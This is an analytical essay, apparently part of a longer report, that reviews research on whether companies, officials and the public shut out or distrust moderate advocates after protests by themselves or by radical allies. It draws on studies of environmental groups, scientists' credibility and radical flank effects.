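*Frenemies* (Odziemkowska, 2022) covers 500 large American companies and 136 environmental groups from 1988 to 2012. The companies and groups clashed more than 1,800 times and formed 357 partnerships. With 68,000 possible pairs, partnership was rare even between companies and groups that had never clashed. Moderate groups, which want to reform existing practices, formed partnerships more often than radical ones, which want to replace whole systems.

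An earlier version of the study, in her thesis, covered 300 companies and 118 groups. Environmental groups had targeted 118 of the companies, and 54 of these (46%) had a partnership. At most 9 of the other 182 companies (5%) had one. Companies do not respond to attacks by shutting out environmental groups altogether.

That comparison is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it looks. Large companies with famous brands attract both protesters and partners. A company under attack can also turn to a group other than its attacker. After a campaign over toxic materials in electronics, Sony warned others in its industry about well-organized environmental groups and suggested looking for support from "reliable NGOs", presumably not the groups running the campaign.

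Premise 2 is about whether the attackers themselves lose access. Odziemkowska tests this indirectly, by including in the statistical models how often each group had clashed with each company in the previous year. In the simpler models, a group that had recently fought a company was more likely to be its partner. In the fuller models, where the effect of conflict can depend on the movement and the company, recent clashes made no significant difference.

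Neither version shows a penalty, but the fuller models could easily have missed one. The chance that a given group and company were partners in a given year was about 0.2%. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that a clash could have cut that chance by as much as two-thirds without the model detecting it. The groups also chose which companies to confront, and may have picked ones they thought would negotiate.

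The most confrontational groups formed few partnerships, perhaps because companies avoided them or because they did not want partners. In a smaller set of companies between 2002 and 2012, the Sierra Club mounted 130 challenges, Greenpeace 92 and PETA 70, and none of them was among the groups with the most partnerships. The Environmental Defense Fund led that list with 26, followed by The Nature Conservancy with 23. Two groups ranked high on both lists. The Natural Resources Defense Council had 39 challenges and 8 partnerships, and Ceres, which presses companies on sustainability, had 43 challenges and 3 partnerships.

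Two further findings suggest that the groups' own reluctance to partner matters a great deal. The first is that, among companies that had faced twelve challenges in the previous year, a partnership was about twice as likely with a group from a movement whose radicals and moderates often worked together as with one from a deeply divided movement. Odziemkowska thinks moderates in united movements can discuss a partnership with radical allies first, so they have less reason to fear a public attack.

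Among companies facing twelve challenges, those that had usually given ground to activists were about 3.5 times as likely to have a partnership as those that had usually resisted. A group worried about greenwashing would prefer a company that has changed before, so a group that wants access to a stubborn company may itself be reluctant to partner with it.

### Refusals that nobody records

More than half of Odziemkowska's sources for partnerships were press releases, and the rest were news reports and company filings. Companies like to announce partnerships, but they have no reason to announce that they turned a group down. Suppose the adviser's charity pickets an electricity company and its head of sustainability stops answering her emails. A database like Odziemkowska's would probably record the picket, but it would miss the unanswered emails and any partnership that both sides kept secret.

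The evidence also leaves out ordinary meetings. A company might refuse to form a partnership with a group that has attacked it but still talk to that group every month. It might also partner with a harmless group, mainly for publicity, and rarely talk to it. A bid for a board seat is one of the few requests for access that outsiders can follow, though most groups ask for far less. ARCS, an association for research on corporate sustainability, mentions that Wayne Pacelle, then head of the Humane Society of the United States, campaigned unsuccessfully for a seat on the board of Tyson Foods, one of his organization's main targets.

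### What companies do after repeated conflict

Mary-Hunter McDonnell has studied how companies change after activists target them. Her paper *Radical Repertoires* examines companies that join activist groups in boycotting a third party. In 2004, for instance, Nordstrom and H&M joined PETA's boycott over shearing practices in the Australian wool industry.

McDonnell studied 300 large companies and 210 boycotts between 1993 and 2007, according to *When Companies Become Social Activists*, a strategy+business summary of an earlier version of the study. Of those boycotts, 47 won concessions. Companies tended to join the activists when the conflict was visibly hurting their reputations and their market performance had dipped under pressure. Many kept up the alliance after the boycott. These companies apparently found it better to work with hostile groups than to shut them out.

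Companies that sponsored a campaign with activists faced, on average, 56% fewer challenges the following year. Some of that drop might have happened anyway. Suppose activists usually target a company about once a year, but one year they target it four times, and the company then joins a boycott. If the number of challenges falls back to one the next year, the company will seem to have cut conflict by 75%, even if joining had no effect.

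McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, asked whether repeated conflict makes companies more willing to listen. They followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and counted the boycotts and social-issue shareholder proposals each faced. A shareholder proposal is a request that investors put to a company's annual meeting, and activist groups often buy shares to submit one.

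The company can agree to the request before the vote, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, for permission to exclude it. McDonnell and colleagues combined these responses into a yearly score. If P is the number of proposals the company accepted, N the number it tried to exclude and V the total, the score is

(P² − PN) / V² when P is larger than N, and (PN − N²) / V² when N is larger than P.

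The score is zero when P and N are equal. A company that receives ten proposals, accepts six, fights two and lets shareholders vote on the other two scores (36 − 12) / 100 = 0.24. Scores range from −1 for a company that fights every proposal to 1 for a company that accepts them all.

Companies that faced more challenges were more likely to start publishing social responsibility reports or to set up a board committee on social responsibility. McDonnell and colleagues matched 121 such changes with companies that had been about as likely to make the change but had not. Companies that made the change became more receptive to shareholder proposals relative to the matched companies, and the difference remained four years later. Part of the difference arose because the matched companies became less receptive over the same period.

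Nike, for example, resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, then adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 after protests at more than 40 universities. In 2001 it began issuing social responsibility reports and created a board committee on the subject. It later worked with Greenpeace. Over two decades, it gave in to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders submitted.

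Data on the same 300 companies from a single point in time would have suggested the opposite, because the companies that activists targeted most also resisted most. Activists may have chosen companies that were already resistant, a selection effect like those in the surveys of groups.

The study provides less evidence about what happens to a particular protester. The greater openness benefits anyone who submits a proposal, so the group that gets a hearing may not be the one that ran the boycott. Having a proposal accepted is also a limited form of access. McDonnell and King describe a common alternative to listening, in which a boycotted company advertises its good works without acknowledging the movement or its complaint.

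### Greenpeace and Coca-Cola

In the late 1990s Greenpeace campaigned against Coca-Cola over hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Coca-Cola responded by working with Greenpeace on refrigeration technology, and together they put refrigerators and vending machines free of these gases into use.

Greenpeace says it never takes money from companies or governments, so Coca-Cola could not have bought its cooperation with a donation. By working with Greenpeace, the company got an end to the group's campaigning against it on air emissions and climate change. By 2007 a Coca-Cola director was praising the value of an activist partner.

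So Greenpeace's earlier campaign against Coca-Cola did not stop the company from working with it. Coca-Cola also accepted a partner that kept fighting other companies, as Greenpeace's 92 challenges between 2002 and 2012 show. But Greenpeace stopped campaigning against Coca-Cola on the subject of their joint work, so the case doesn't show that a company will keep working with a group that is still attacking it on the same issue. Those terms could be a serious drawback for a group that wants to keep up the pressure.

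Other environmental groups also challenged Coca-Cola less often, going from about four times a year in the four years before the collaboration to about once every two years in the four years after it. The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Earth Island Institute had all campaigned against the company before.

Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, worked with The Nature Conservancy and Conservation International to protect forests but saw no drop in challenges. Across the companies with partnerships, the average number of challenges fell only from 0.96 to 0.81.

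Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, tried to explain the variation using data on 600 American companies and 136 environmental groups. Companies faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits after working with a group that was more confrontational or better connected within the movement. Criticism from the media and others also fell. Odziemkowska and McDonnell used differences in willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to the conflicts, to reduce the risk that companies with fading conflicts were just better at finding partners.

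In an earlier version of the study, which covered 179 companies, those whose partner had challenged no one in the previous year faced an average of 1.38 challenges, compared with 0.62 for those whose partner had mounted at least one challenge. The partner's respectability, measured by how often Congress invited it to testify, made no significant difference. If these findings are right, a group that gives up confrontation to look respectable may become less useful to companies that want to calm their critics.

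That version had less evidence on connections. A group seemed less likely to challenge a company if it shared a board member with the company's partner. But only about 135 of the 131,921 yearly observations involved such a link through a one-to-one partnership. At the average rate, that many observations would have included less than one challenge, so finding none would prove little. The later study had many more companies, so its result deserves more weight.

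A company interested in new technology also has reasons to deal with both kinds of groups. In *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation*, Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025) found that conflict over climate issues led companies to file more patents close to their existing expertise, while partnerships led to more unusual combinations of knowledge. Partnerships that followed a conflict may have weakened these effects, so a company that cooperates only after a conflict may gain less.

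### What the group risks with its own side

A group that both fights companies and works with them may face the greater danger from its supporters and allies. When Pollution Probe, a Canadian environmental group, agreed to certify a grocery chain's products, Greenpeace demonstrated and handed out satirical leaflets at the shops. Pollution Probe laid off staff, and its executive director resigned. In Michigan, a local branch of the Sierra Club disbanded in protest at the national organization's deal with Clorox, a maker of bleach and other cleaning products.

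Environmental groups rarely criticize one another. Odziemkowska found 72 cases in her thesis data. Criticism was more frequent in divided movements, and groups that had cooperated more with companies in the previous year were more likely to be criticized. Fear of criticism may prevent many more partnerships than criticism itself does, especially among groups that could not survive a fall in donations.

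A partner's misconduct can also cost a group money. According to Chicago Booth's *2017–18 Year in Review*, contributions to activist groups that had worked with BP fell after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Odziemkowska puts the fall at more than 50% and says it also affected groups that had worked with other oil and gas companies. Donors evidently gave less because of these associations.

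Groups that specialize in cooperation are less exposed to criticism for working with companies. B Lab, which certifies companies as socially and environmentally responsible, attracts less criticism from other groups because they expect it to work with business. A group that boycotts one company and partners with another three months later cannot rely on that expectation. Its supporters may ask which side it is on, even if both companies are still willing to meet it.

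## Whether experts who protest are believed less

Officials and companies can keep meeting a critic but believe her less. For many insiders, losing credibility would be worse than losing access, because trusted information is most of what they offer a gatekeeper. Suppose the adviser at the environmental charity joins a climate march on Saturday. Her contact still meets her on Monday, but he may now wonder whether her cost estimates reflect the evidence or her convictions.

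Most experiments on this question are about climate scientists, who also depend on looking impartial. The experiments cover conduct from mild to drastic. Racimo and colleagues (2022), in *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics*, define advocacy as taking a public stance in support of a cause, and activism as more direct forms of advocacy, such as petitioning or protesting. Some activists go further and risk arrest by openly defying a law or an authority.

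### Recommending a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. One of the researchers describes the design in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* The posts represented six levels of advocacy. Five of the six did no measurable harm to Wilson's credibility or his colleagues', according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists than previously*. The exception was a post supporting nuclear power.

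Wilson probably didn't lose credibility just because nuclear power is a specific policy. *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*, by the blogger dana1981 (2017), reports that Wilson's credibility survived other specific recommendations. Perhaps people disliked this particular policy, or did not expect it from a climate scientist. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which climate scientists gained credibility when they wrote opinion articles suggesting education campaigns, but not when they called for regulation. So an expert's risk seems to depend on how contentious her recommendation is. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed Kotcher's findings but warned colleagues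 not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

Experts appear to be able to speak out on uncontentious subjects almost everywhere without losing credibility. In *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust across political regimes*, Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024) showed short news items about fictional scientists to 8,441 people in ten countries. People rated scientists who were outspoken in public and on social media as slightly more honest than those who were not, by 0.028 points on a four-point scale, and no less competent. But the researchers deliberately avoided polarized topics such as climate change and vaccines, where an expert would worry most about speaking out.

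Many people say they want scientists to get involved in policy. In *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2021), about 70% of the Germans and 74% of the Americans surveyed wanted climate scientists to advocate specific policies. Naomi Oreskes, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American that the climate scientists surveyed were more reticent than the public, although Thürmer and colleagues describe the opposite. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that majorities in most countries also wanted scientists to engage more in policymaking. However, a voter may approve of scientists taking part in politics and still believe them less once they do.

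### Attending rallies

To test conventional activism, Thürmer and colleagues asked 491 Americans in July 2024 to read two statements that appeared to come from environmental scientists. One scientist attended rallies, wrote to politicians and belonged to activist groups, while the other gave television interviews and wrote for the general public. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a small gap of 0.15 standard deviations. They also thought the activist was slightly more hypocritical, but no less moral or friendly, and they agreed with the two statements about equally.

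The rallies may not have caused even this small loss. The activist also said that her research was closely aligned with her politics, whereas the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Participants could have rated the activist lower for that statement alone. The adviser could go on a march without telling anyone that her cost estimates are aligned with her politics.

### Getting arrested

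In September 2025, Thürmer and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 636 Americans compared a scientist who broke the law with one who only taught and did research. The first scientist organized street protests outside company offices, and she had recently been arrested for trying to block trains carrying gas or plastic goods to a port.

| Rating | Teaching scientist | Arrested scientist | Gap in standard deviations |
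|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 6.24 | 5.42 | 0.63 |
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 8.15 | 6.71 | 0.54 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 1.75 | 2.49 | 0.52 |
| Trust in others in the field (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.13 | 0.25 |
| Concern for the environment (1–7) | 6.19 | 5.96 | 0.19 |

These losses are much larger than those from attending rallies, though at 6.71 out of 10, people still trusted her findings more than they doubted them. Her colleagues also lost some trust through their association with her.

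The design probably exaggerates the gap. Every participant read about both scientists, one after the other, which encourages comparison. Only the teaching scientist was described as answering questions openly and giving "evidence-based information". The arrested scientist also organized protests and urged people to take drastic action, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from the arrest itself.

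A larger experiment, reported in *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), found no loss of credibility. In October 2024, 2,856 Americans each read one version of a news article about a protest against offshore drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, joined the protest in some versions, only endorsed it in others, and did not appear in the rest.

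Fraser's involvement did not change how much people trusted environmental scientists in general. The results were about 38 times as likely if his involvement made no difference as if it made one, which is very strong evidence. People also trusted Fraser about as much when he joined the protest as when he endorsed it, but here the ratio was only 1.85, so the evidence is weak. Participants supported the activists much less when the activists broke the law, but showed no clear sign of trusting Fraser less for backing a blockade instead of a march.

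The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Dablander and colleagues did not measure trust in Fraser when he neither endorsed nor joined the protest. Endorsing it may already have reduced his credibility, so that joining reduced it little further. Thürmer and colleagues did include a scientist who stayed out, and most of the credibility loss they found could have come from endorsing the protest rather than joining it.

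The results on other scientists also differ, perhaps because Thürmer and colleagues asked about people working on the arrested scientist's own topic, while Dablander and colleagues asked about environmental scientists in general. Many of Dablander's participants may barely have noticed Fraser, since only 29% of those who read about him mentioned a scientist's involvement when they summarized the article. People skimming the news may be just as inattentive, but the adviser's contact would certainly notice if the police arrested the adviser.

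An expert who is arrested at a protest probably loses some credibility compared with one who stays out of protest, but not much compared with one who publicly backs the same protest. Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* and concluded that the effects depend on the advocate, the audience and the kind of advocacy. The reviewers include Dablander, Sachisthal and Cologna, so they were partly assessing their own work. The effects researchers have found, in either direction, have tended to be modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*.

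### Whose trust falls

In the arrest experiment, credibility fell less among people on the left, people who trusted science and people who already behaved in environmentally friendly ways. Self-described activists rated the credibility of the teaching scientist's findings at 8.88 and the arrested scientist's at 8.10. Among everyone else, the rating fell from 7.79 to 5.98. Activists who ask their friends whether an arrest would harm a scientist's reputation will therefore tend to get an answer that is too reassuring.

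Dablander and colleagues found no sign that Fraser's involvement affected Republicans and Democrats differently. But when Matthew Motta surveyed Americans just before and just after the 2017 March for Science, he found that liberals had come to think better of scientists and conservatives worse. Averaging across all respondents could have hidden both changes.

Open support for a political party can damage a scientist's credibility more than support for a cause. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) asked 1,704 Americans to rate fictional scientists, each with a short Twitter biography and a real tweet. On average, respondents found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. They found moderate Republicans 9% less credible and moderate Democrats 7% less.

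Much of this came from respondents who disagreed with the scientist. Democrats rated strongly Republican scientists 60% lower than neutral ones, and Republicans rated strongly Democratic scientists 26% lower. Republicans found moderately Republican scientists slightly more credible than neutral ones. Whether the tweet was about the scientist's own field made no detectable difference, so expertise did not protect scientists who took sides.

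Alabrese and colleagues also asked 128 scientists, who predicted a larger penalty than the experiment found. Experts may therefore keep quiet partly because they overestimate the penalty for speaking out.

### Whether officials react as the public does

None of these experiments tested officials. The closest is a smaller test in which Alabrese and colleagues showed similar profiles to 135 journalists, who deal with experts as part of their work. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democrats 5% less credible, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. Many of the journalists were liberal, and the conservative ones favoured Republicans, so professional experience evidently does not remove political bias.

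But the journalists, like the public, were judging strangers from a few lines of text. An official who has worked with the adviser for years has better evidence. Suppose a stranger's first impression of her counts as much as checking five of her figures and finding four correct, or 80%. The official has checked 50 of her figures and found 40 correct, which is also 80%. If each of them counts the news of her arrest as two more wrong figures, the stranger's estimate falls to four out of seven, or 57%, while the official's falls only to 40 out of 52, or 77%.

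If officials reason this way, a new adviser has much more credibility to lose than an established one. Officials can separate a person's politics from her competence, as the organizer who cancelled Dan Kaszeta's talk did.

An official's private trust may not be enough, though, because he often has to persuade other people. If he puts the adviser's cost estimate in a published report, an opponent can dismiss it as an activist's work, which makes it less useful to the official even if he believes it. This should worry the adviser most under a right-wing government, if trust falls furthest among the minister's own supporters.

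Officials may also expect more neutrality from an adviser than the public does. A civil servant who has to defend a decision in court may prefer an expert with no known opinions, even if voters don't mind a scientist caring about the climate. Experiments on the public can't show how common this preference is among officials.

### Whether silence costs credibility too

Some scientists think that if an expert warns of catastrophe and then carries on as normal instead of protesting, her audience may conclude that she does not really believe the warning. Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry (2024) argue in *Actions speak louder than words* that the gravity of the environmental crisis requires scientists to put their words into action. On this view, an arrest makes a warning more believable because few people would risk arrest for something they did not believe.

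The best evidence so far suggests that an arrest makes a scientist seem less sincere, not more. In the experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, participants rated the arrested scientist as more hypocritical than the teaching scientist, less honest and sincere, and slightly less concerned about the environment. They also said they were less likely to change their own behaviour after reading about her.

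However, in Rachel Friedman's 2024 experiment, as Dablander and colleagues describe it, undergraduates did not find a scientist significantly less credible when she had engaged in civil disobedience than when she had only urged people to act. The students read about her in an article on falling wind speeds caused by climate change, and they saw a greater risk to humanity when she had engaged in civil disobedience. But they were mostly left-leaning and already supported environmental action.

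The arrest experiment does not fairly test silence either, because the teaching scientist never gave a grave warning that her silence could contradict. The questions on hypocrisy also included whether the scientist blamed others for things she did herself, which is an easier charge to make against a campaigner than a lecturer. In a better test, both scientists would give the same warning of catastrophe, but only one would protest.

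## When moderates are blamed for what radicals do

The adviser at the environmental charity may never march or risk arrest and still lose access or credibility because of someone else's blockade. According to premise 3, gatekeepers blame moderates for what radicals do. The experiments on scientists had conflicting results on whether people also trust a protester's colleagues less. Researchers have studied protest groups much more. Most of these studies measure public support, and many suggest that radicals help moderates.

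### Blame and contrast

The adviser would be blamed in three steps. Her contact at the ministry hears about the blockade. He groups her charity with the people blocking the door, perhaps as "climate activists". Then he trusts her less or sees her less often.

The official might use that label because he believes the charity is working with the blockaders. Or he might know that it isn't, but expect a journalist or his minister to miss the difference. In that case he would still trust the adviser's figures but cancel the meeting anyway. Members of the public seldom have to worry about how their opinion of a charity looks to others, so a survey of the public would miss a cautious official's reasoning.

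The blockade could also help her. Suppose the charity's request for a carbon tax seemed pushy to the official last month. It looks reasonable now that people have chained themselves to his door and demanded an end to oil within a year, and he may be glad to have somebody calm to talk to. Psychologists call this effect "contrast" and the spread of blame "assimilation" (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*). Both can happen in the same person, and most studies measure only the net effect.

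### Donations to civil rights groups

The idea that radicals help moderates draws heavily on research on the American civil rights movement. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan (1990) explains that Haines counted outside money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. If white donors had blamed the moderates for what the radicals did, their donations to the moderates should have fallen as the radicals became more prominent. Haines found that these donations rose, according to Social Change Lab, a research organization that studies protest.

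Some of these donors, such as foundations and government departments, resemble gatekeepers more than survey respondents do, because they give money at their own discretion and may have to defend their choices. They may have funded moderates because they wanted an alternative to the radicals, and a minister could meet the adviser for the same reason.

But the totals do not show why people gave. Civil rights dominated the news in those years, which might have raised donations whatever the radicals did. Simpson and colleagues add that causation can run the other way in such data, because a group may turn to radical tactics when a moderate rival is winning more attention and support.

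It is also hard to say who the moderates were. Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radical organizations. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, classifies groups by how legitimate their aims, language and tactics seem to the relevant outsiders. By that definition, the adviser's charity could seem moderate to an energy official and radical to a treasury official.

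### Experiments on the public

In an experiment, the researcher decides who reads about radicals, which rules out reverse causation. Simpson and colleagues ran one experiment on animal rights and another on climate change. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The first group used either peaceful or radical tactics, while the second was always the same peaceful group. The radical animal rights activists blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood and entrails. The radical climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

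The peaceful group gained from the comparison with radicals. Average support for it was 5.25 out of 7 when it appeared beside radical animal rights activists and 5.01 when it appeared beside peaceful ones. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about radicals would support the peaceful group more than a randomly chosen person who had not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

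Radical tactics increased support for the peaceful group, but radical demands, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, did not significantly change that support. Republicans and Democrats reacted in much the same way.

Simpson and colleagues also found slight signs of blame in the climate experiment. Part of the gain came from participants thinking that other people approved of the peaceful group. After the researchers accounted for this, the radicals' tactics slightly reduced support for the peaceful group. They also warn that their design may favour contrast between the two groups, because participants read about them in quick succession.

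*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea with invented newspaper articles. The articles in a British experiment described students protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and those in an American experiment described residents protesting against fracking. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the catering experiment with Americans. The table compares all five experiments, with rough margins of error based on the number of participants.

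| Experiment | Participants compared | Peaceful group's gain from having a radical neighbour (standard deviations) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, US | 1,116 | 0.14 | ±0.12 |
| Climate, US | 1,656 | 0.14 | ±0.10 |
| University catering, UK | 319 | 0.50 | ±0.22 |
| Fracking, US | 305 | 0.16 | ±0.22 |
| University catering repeated, US | 127 | 0.03 | ±0.35 |

Kane found almost no gain when he tried to replicate the result. His finding is hard to reconcile with a gain as large as 0.50, but it is as consistent with a gain of 0.14 as with no gain. The true effect is probably small, and it may depend on the audience. In the fracking experiment, only people who already sympathized with the environmental cause supported the peaceful group significantly more when a violent group was active alongside it.

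A much larger experiment also found no gain in support for a more moderate climate group. Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, showed 8,001 French people either a control condition or one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. Premise 3 would predict that the moderate group also lost support, but the researchers do not report this.

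Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 British adults. The researchers likewise found that disruptive activists lost support, but found no sign that the wider climate movement did. The experiments disagree about whether moderates gain, but none shows the public turning against a peaceful group because of a radical one.

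### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Outside the laboratory, people hear about protests over weeks and among other news. In November 2022, activists from the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto its overhead gantries. Social Change Lab surveyed people through the polling company YouGov just before the protests, and surveyed 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in 2024. Simpson had also led the experiments on animal rights and climate.

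The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, an established environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

The protests may not have caused this. COP27, that year's United Nations climate conference, took place at the same time, and people who followed it would probably have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that such people should also have become more supportive of climate policy, but those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had not. That is a fair answer, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, if the published estimates are in points on the survey's own scales. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have encouraged people to compare them.

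### Right-leaning readers in Germany

In Germany, Fridays for Future mostly held authorized demonstrations, while Last Generation blocked roads and vandalized buildings and artworks. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from 2018 to 2023 by their attitude to Fridays for Future.

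For every ten extra articles newspapers had published about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at a left-leaning outlet and fell by 5% at a right-leaning one. Ten extra articles about Fridays for Future itself lowered the odds by 10% at the left-leaning outlet and raised them by 4% at the right-leaning one.

Last Generation brought Fridays for Future no lasting gain. In comments on the left-leaning *Zeit*, support for Fridays for Future grew half as fast with accumulating coverage of Last Generation as with accumulating coverage of Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news articles are unusually engaged, and nearly all the comments analysed came from two outlets, *Zeit* and *Welt*. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that part of the public blames moderates for what radicals do.

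A politician may care more about his own voters' views than about the average. Suppose that after a blockade, support for the adviser's charity rises by 6 points among the 60% of voters who oppose the government and falls by 2 points among the 40% who back it. Overall support rises by 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 points, so a pollster would report that the radicals had helped the charity, even though the minister's own voters now like it less.

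### Politicians and boycotted companies

McDonnell and Werner's research on boycotted companies is still the best evidence on gatekeepers themselves. *Blacklisted Benefactors* reports that the share of a company's campaign donations that politicians returned rose by 1.6 percentage points in the quarter after a boycott, nearly doubling. The companies also gave less after a boycott, perhaps because they expected refusals, so the refunds may understate how unwelcome their money had become.

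The published version, summarized in Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses*, also reports a drop in government contracts and invitations to testify before Congress. An invitation to testify is close to what the adviser wants from her ministry. Civil servants may react similarly. *Blacklisted Benefactors* cites work by Hiatt and Park, who found that regulators were less likely to approve genetically modified plant products after public protests against them.

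Even if refunds doubled to about 3% of donations, politicians still kept the other 97%. Contact also continued through other channels. McDonnell and Werner's *Into the Dark* reports that lobbying and chief executives' personal donations both rose after boycotts. Politicians seem more afraid of being seen with a boycotted company than uninterested in what it has to offer.

These companies were also the targets of protest, whereas the adviser is a sympathizer. To support premise 3 directly, McDonnell and Werner would have had to show that politicians also avoided organizations that sympathized with the boycott.

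One comparison in *Blacklisted Benefactors* comes a little closer to testing this. The share of a parent company's donations that politicians returned rose by about 2 percentage points when activists boycotted the company by name, but did not rise significantly when they boycotted only a subsidiary or brand. Owning a brand is a much stronger connection than agreeing with a protest group, yet politicians did not clearly punish companies even for that. But with fewer companies in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest penalty. The published version also does not include this comparison among its three key conditions, which McDonnell gives as media attention, the political importance of the issue and the company's status.

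There is less evidence on how gatekeepers treat a protest group's own allies. Established environmental groups continued to testify to Congress after the Sunrise Movement's sit-ins, though the Democrats' return to power may have hidden some damage. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) studied Texas women's campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. One women's group distanced itself from another to win support from the political elite, and McCammon and colleagues conclude that conflict between the groups helped the movement reach important goals. The case shows that gatekeepers can tell allies apart, at least when one of them works hard to make the difference clear. But because the campaign succeeded, we can't use it to estimate how often politicians refuse to make the distinction.

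### What makes blame more likely

The evidence is mixed on whether violence by radicals turns people against moderates. Dasch and colleagues cite studies finding that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and that Green parties won fewer votes near places where activists had committed environmental sabotage. But a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests linked a mixture of peaceful and violent protest nearby to more support among conservatives for the movement's main policy goals. In the experiments, peaceful groups gained support even when radicals threw stones or injured a security guard.

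These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments asked about a peaceful group by name, while the studies of real violence mostly measured support for a whole movement, its policies or a party. Violence could make a cause less popular and still make its peaceful groups look better than the violent ones. An official would also have another reason for caution, because being photographed with an ally of people who threw stones would embarrass him more than if those people had only sat in a road.

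Whether outsiders see separate groups probably matters more. Participants in the experiments read about two organizations with different names and methods, so the difference was about as clear as it could be. Social Change Lab suspects that radicals help moderates most in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart. In a small movement with two or three known organizations, an official may not know which one blocked his door. The difference may also become less clear over time, since Simpson and colleagues suggest that contrast is strongest when people hear about both groups close together. A year after the blockade, a new official might remember only that climate activists caused trouble.

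None of these experiments varied whether the groups shared funders or staff. Such ties plausibly increase blame, because they are harder to explain away than a shared opinion. Blame can spread without a direct tie, as it did to partners of other oil companies after BP's spill. But a tie would still make the adviser's position worse, because her charity could truthfully deny taking part in the blockade but could not deny a connection to its organizers.

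A tie is most dangerous when somebody gains by publicizing it. Simpson and colleagues expect that if opponents persuade the public that the moderate and radical groups are really one, they could cancel the moderates' gain or turn it into a loss. Politicians already use each other's ties to donors in this way. *Blacklisted Benefactors* recounts that when regulators accused the bank Goldman Sachs of deceiving investors, journalists listed the politicians who had taken its money, and their opponents called on them to give it back. British Conservatives similarly attacked the Labour Party over a donor who had also funded Just Stop Oil.

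Publicity also seems to matter in McDonnell and Werner's data. When newspapers covered a boycott more than once, the share of donations that politicians returned rose by about 3.4 percentage points. The share did not rise significantly when newspapers reported only the boycott's announcement, as they did for 70% of the boycotts. The adviser is therefore probably safer with officials whom no journalist or rival is watching than with a minister whose opponents want to link him to the blockade.

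## The attacks on the Labour Party over a Just Stop Oil funder

In 2023 Britain's governing Conservatives were far behind Labour in the polls. A man had given money to both Labour and Just Stop Oil, the group behind the M25 protests, and for months the Conservatives used him to link the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, to the protesters. Their campaign is a useful test of premise 3 because it shows how a party treats someone with radical connections when its opponents are doing all they can to publicize those connections.

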